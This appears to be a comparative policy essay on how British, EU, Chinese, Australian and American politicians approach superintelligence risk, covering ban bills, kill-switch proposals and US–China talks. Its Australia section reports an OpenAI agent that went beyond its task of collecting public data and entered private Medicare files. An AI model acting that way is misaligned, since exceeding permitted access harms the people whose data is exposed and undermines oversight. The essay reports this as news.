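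*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians ControlAI briefed who were not already supporters, about half signed. That suggests few had a party line to defend, though those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than average. Its two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, so their praise for the campaign deserves some skepticism, but anyone can check the signatories' names.

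ControlAI does not give totals by party. The table sorts 44 members of the House of Commons on ControlAI's list by the party they stood for in 2024.

| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Greens | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalists) | 4 | 4 |
| Conservatives | 3 | 121 |
| Northern Irish parties | 2 | 17 |
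| Liberal Democrats | 1 | 72 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

The MPs who signed lean left, and only a small share of the three largest parties' MPs signed. Conservatives are better represented among the signatories from the House of Lords, whose members do not face elections. The list is good evidence that concern crosses party lines in Britain, but it does not indicate that any large party has adopted that concern as policy.

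### Labour against Labour

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That number is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the milder statement.

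Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Applying this definition would not require comparing the system with the best human mathematician, but a specialised hacking program might qualify even if it were useless at most mental tasks. The bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could help build such a system, and commit Britain to seeking an international prohibition.

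One supporter of the bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, told colleagues "we need to take back control". Brexit campaigners used the same slogan in 2016, so the supporter may have been appealing to the right as much as to Labour.

Ministers said a ban was not the right approach, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. The bill was scheduled for its second reading on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted it would make little progress after that.

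The House of Lords has also held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea.

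The main disagreement in Britain is between Labour's backbenchers and its ministers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) argued that the party should keep that promise by outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, wanted Britain to lead a moratorium (*Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Ministers had answered an earlier appeal by saying that existing regulators already covered AI, according to *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* (City AM).

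Companies have had far more access to those ministers than campaigners have. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies that might invest in Britain, so the count doesn't show that lobbying changed their minds.

Burnham moved closer to his backbenchers' position on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that the prospect of AI building better AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute had briefed him that capabilities could outrun human control, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham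 Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of these forbids superintelligence. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 group of large economies in November 2027 (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A year is a long time to wait if he is right about the tipping point. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

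### The European Union

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models, though they do not ban building superintelligence. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test their models for dangers, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

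The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, a majority too large to have come from one side of politics. The vote on the 2026 amendments would be weaker evidence of views on superintelligence, even if fully broken down by party group. The amendments postpone duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026), "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". A left-right split over those duties would mostly reflect attitudes to the cost of regulation.

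It is also unclear whether any party group in the European Parliament wants a ban. The Commission has to propose most EU laws, so members cannot introduce a bill for a ban as Sobel did, and counting bills would miss any who support one. There is less evidence on European parties than on British ones.

In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy, led respectively by a centrist, a Social Democrat and a right-wing nationalist, jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and suggested that companies follow codes of conduct instead. For France and Germany, protecting their young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, probably mattered more than ideology.

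### China

Chinese officials say more about foreign enemies using AI than about AI escaping human control. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article warning that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and threaten China's political security. He singled out American models with advanced hacking abilities. Chen did not mention existential risk or slowing AI development, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. But he wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks soon, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported.

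The article appeared a day after Dario Amodei's essay, but Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that Chen had timed it as a response. The foreign ministry did respond to Amodei. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulation. Guo was answering a question about whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and he was objecting to Amodei's wish to keep China behind. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* presents his answer as China dismissing warnings about AI's dangers, but someone who fears losing control of AI could make the same objection.

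Some Chinese institutions do discuss that fear openly. In its September 2024 AI safety framework, a national standards committee would not rule out AI systems copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has since co-written a framework for managing frontier AI risks, including loss of control.

China has no opposition party, but its officials and scientists have different jobs and interests. A security minister gains authority if AI looks dangerous, while officials responsible for growth want companies to build faster. Chen himself asked for both tighter risk control and independence in key technologies such as chips. The scientist Andrew Yao and the company Z.ai went further than Chen when they signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Outsiders can see these differences, but not how strongly officials argue in private.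 The lack of a Chinese campaign for a ban doesn't show that nobody there wants one, because the government restricts independent campaigning.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither government mentioned stopping or slowing development in its statement.

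The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, and the victim's government had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no general requirement for companies to report such incidents, so if a company doesn't report one, the White House may have nothing to tell Beijing.

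Before the next summit, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation", which is much narrower. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

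On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", saying that superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a notable change, because he had written in September that AI needed no guardrail except a smart president. Ten days after the announcement, the Associated Press contrasted him with Burnham, quoting the September post but not mentioning the new position.

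By early December the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in some military decisions, but they had announced no limit on what either country's companies may build. They also continued to compete during this period. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The talks are weak evidence that a treaty on superintelligence is near, but they are evidence against the claim that the two governments cannot discuss the risks at all.

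### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's debate began with an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to collect public health data got into private files on a portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September by emailing a public inbox (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

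Jason Kwon of OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough" and agreed that officials might never have found the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

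On 10 November, Australia's Labor government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into OpenAI's Medicare breach. It plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from breaking the law. The legislation is expected in 2027, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

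These rules would apply to models far weaker than superintelligence, and ministers have not proposed to ban anything stronger. The evidence comes mostly from Labor politicians and the companies. It does not show where the conservative Coalition or the Greens stand, so it is too early to call the plan bipartisan or contested.

### How unusual is the American split?

| Place | Who raised the issue | Did parties take opposite sides? | Is a leading AI industry at stake? |
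|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientists, campaigners and company heads, then politicians | Party leaders mostly did | Yes |
| Britain | Campaigners and backbenchers, then the prime minister | Not visibly | Partly: Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned |
| European Union | Officials and legislators, while regulating AI in general | Not in the 2024 vote; unclear since | A small one |
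| China | Officials and scientists | No competing parties | Yes |
| Australia | Ministers, after a breach | Unclear | Little beyond data centres |

The American split looks unusual, but these cases can't show what caused it. The United States is the only democracy in the table with a leading AI industry. It also has unlimited campaign spending and a president who can end a legislator's career by endorsing a rival. Any of these three factors might explain the split.

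The comparison weakens the idea that resistance to strict rules is naturally a right-wing position. A Labour government in Britain rejected both a ban and a kill switch, and a Social Democrat in Germany opposed binding rules on general-purpose models. Politicians in office seem reluctant to restrict an industry they hope will bring growth, whatever their party. Australia's ministers had less to lose, because most of the companies they plan to regulate are foreign. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to rent computing power from data centres planned there.

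British MPs may also agree partly because they have not yet had to vote on binding rules. American senators of both parties sounded alike in 2023, when none of them had to vote on a licensing law and Trump had not yet taken a side. A British backbencher can likewise sign ControlAI's statement without voting on anything. If Burnham introduced binding rules for frontier developers, the Conservatives and Reform UK would have to decide whether to oppose them.
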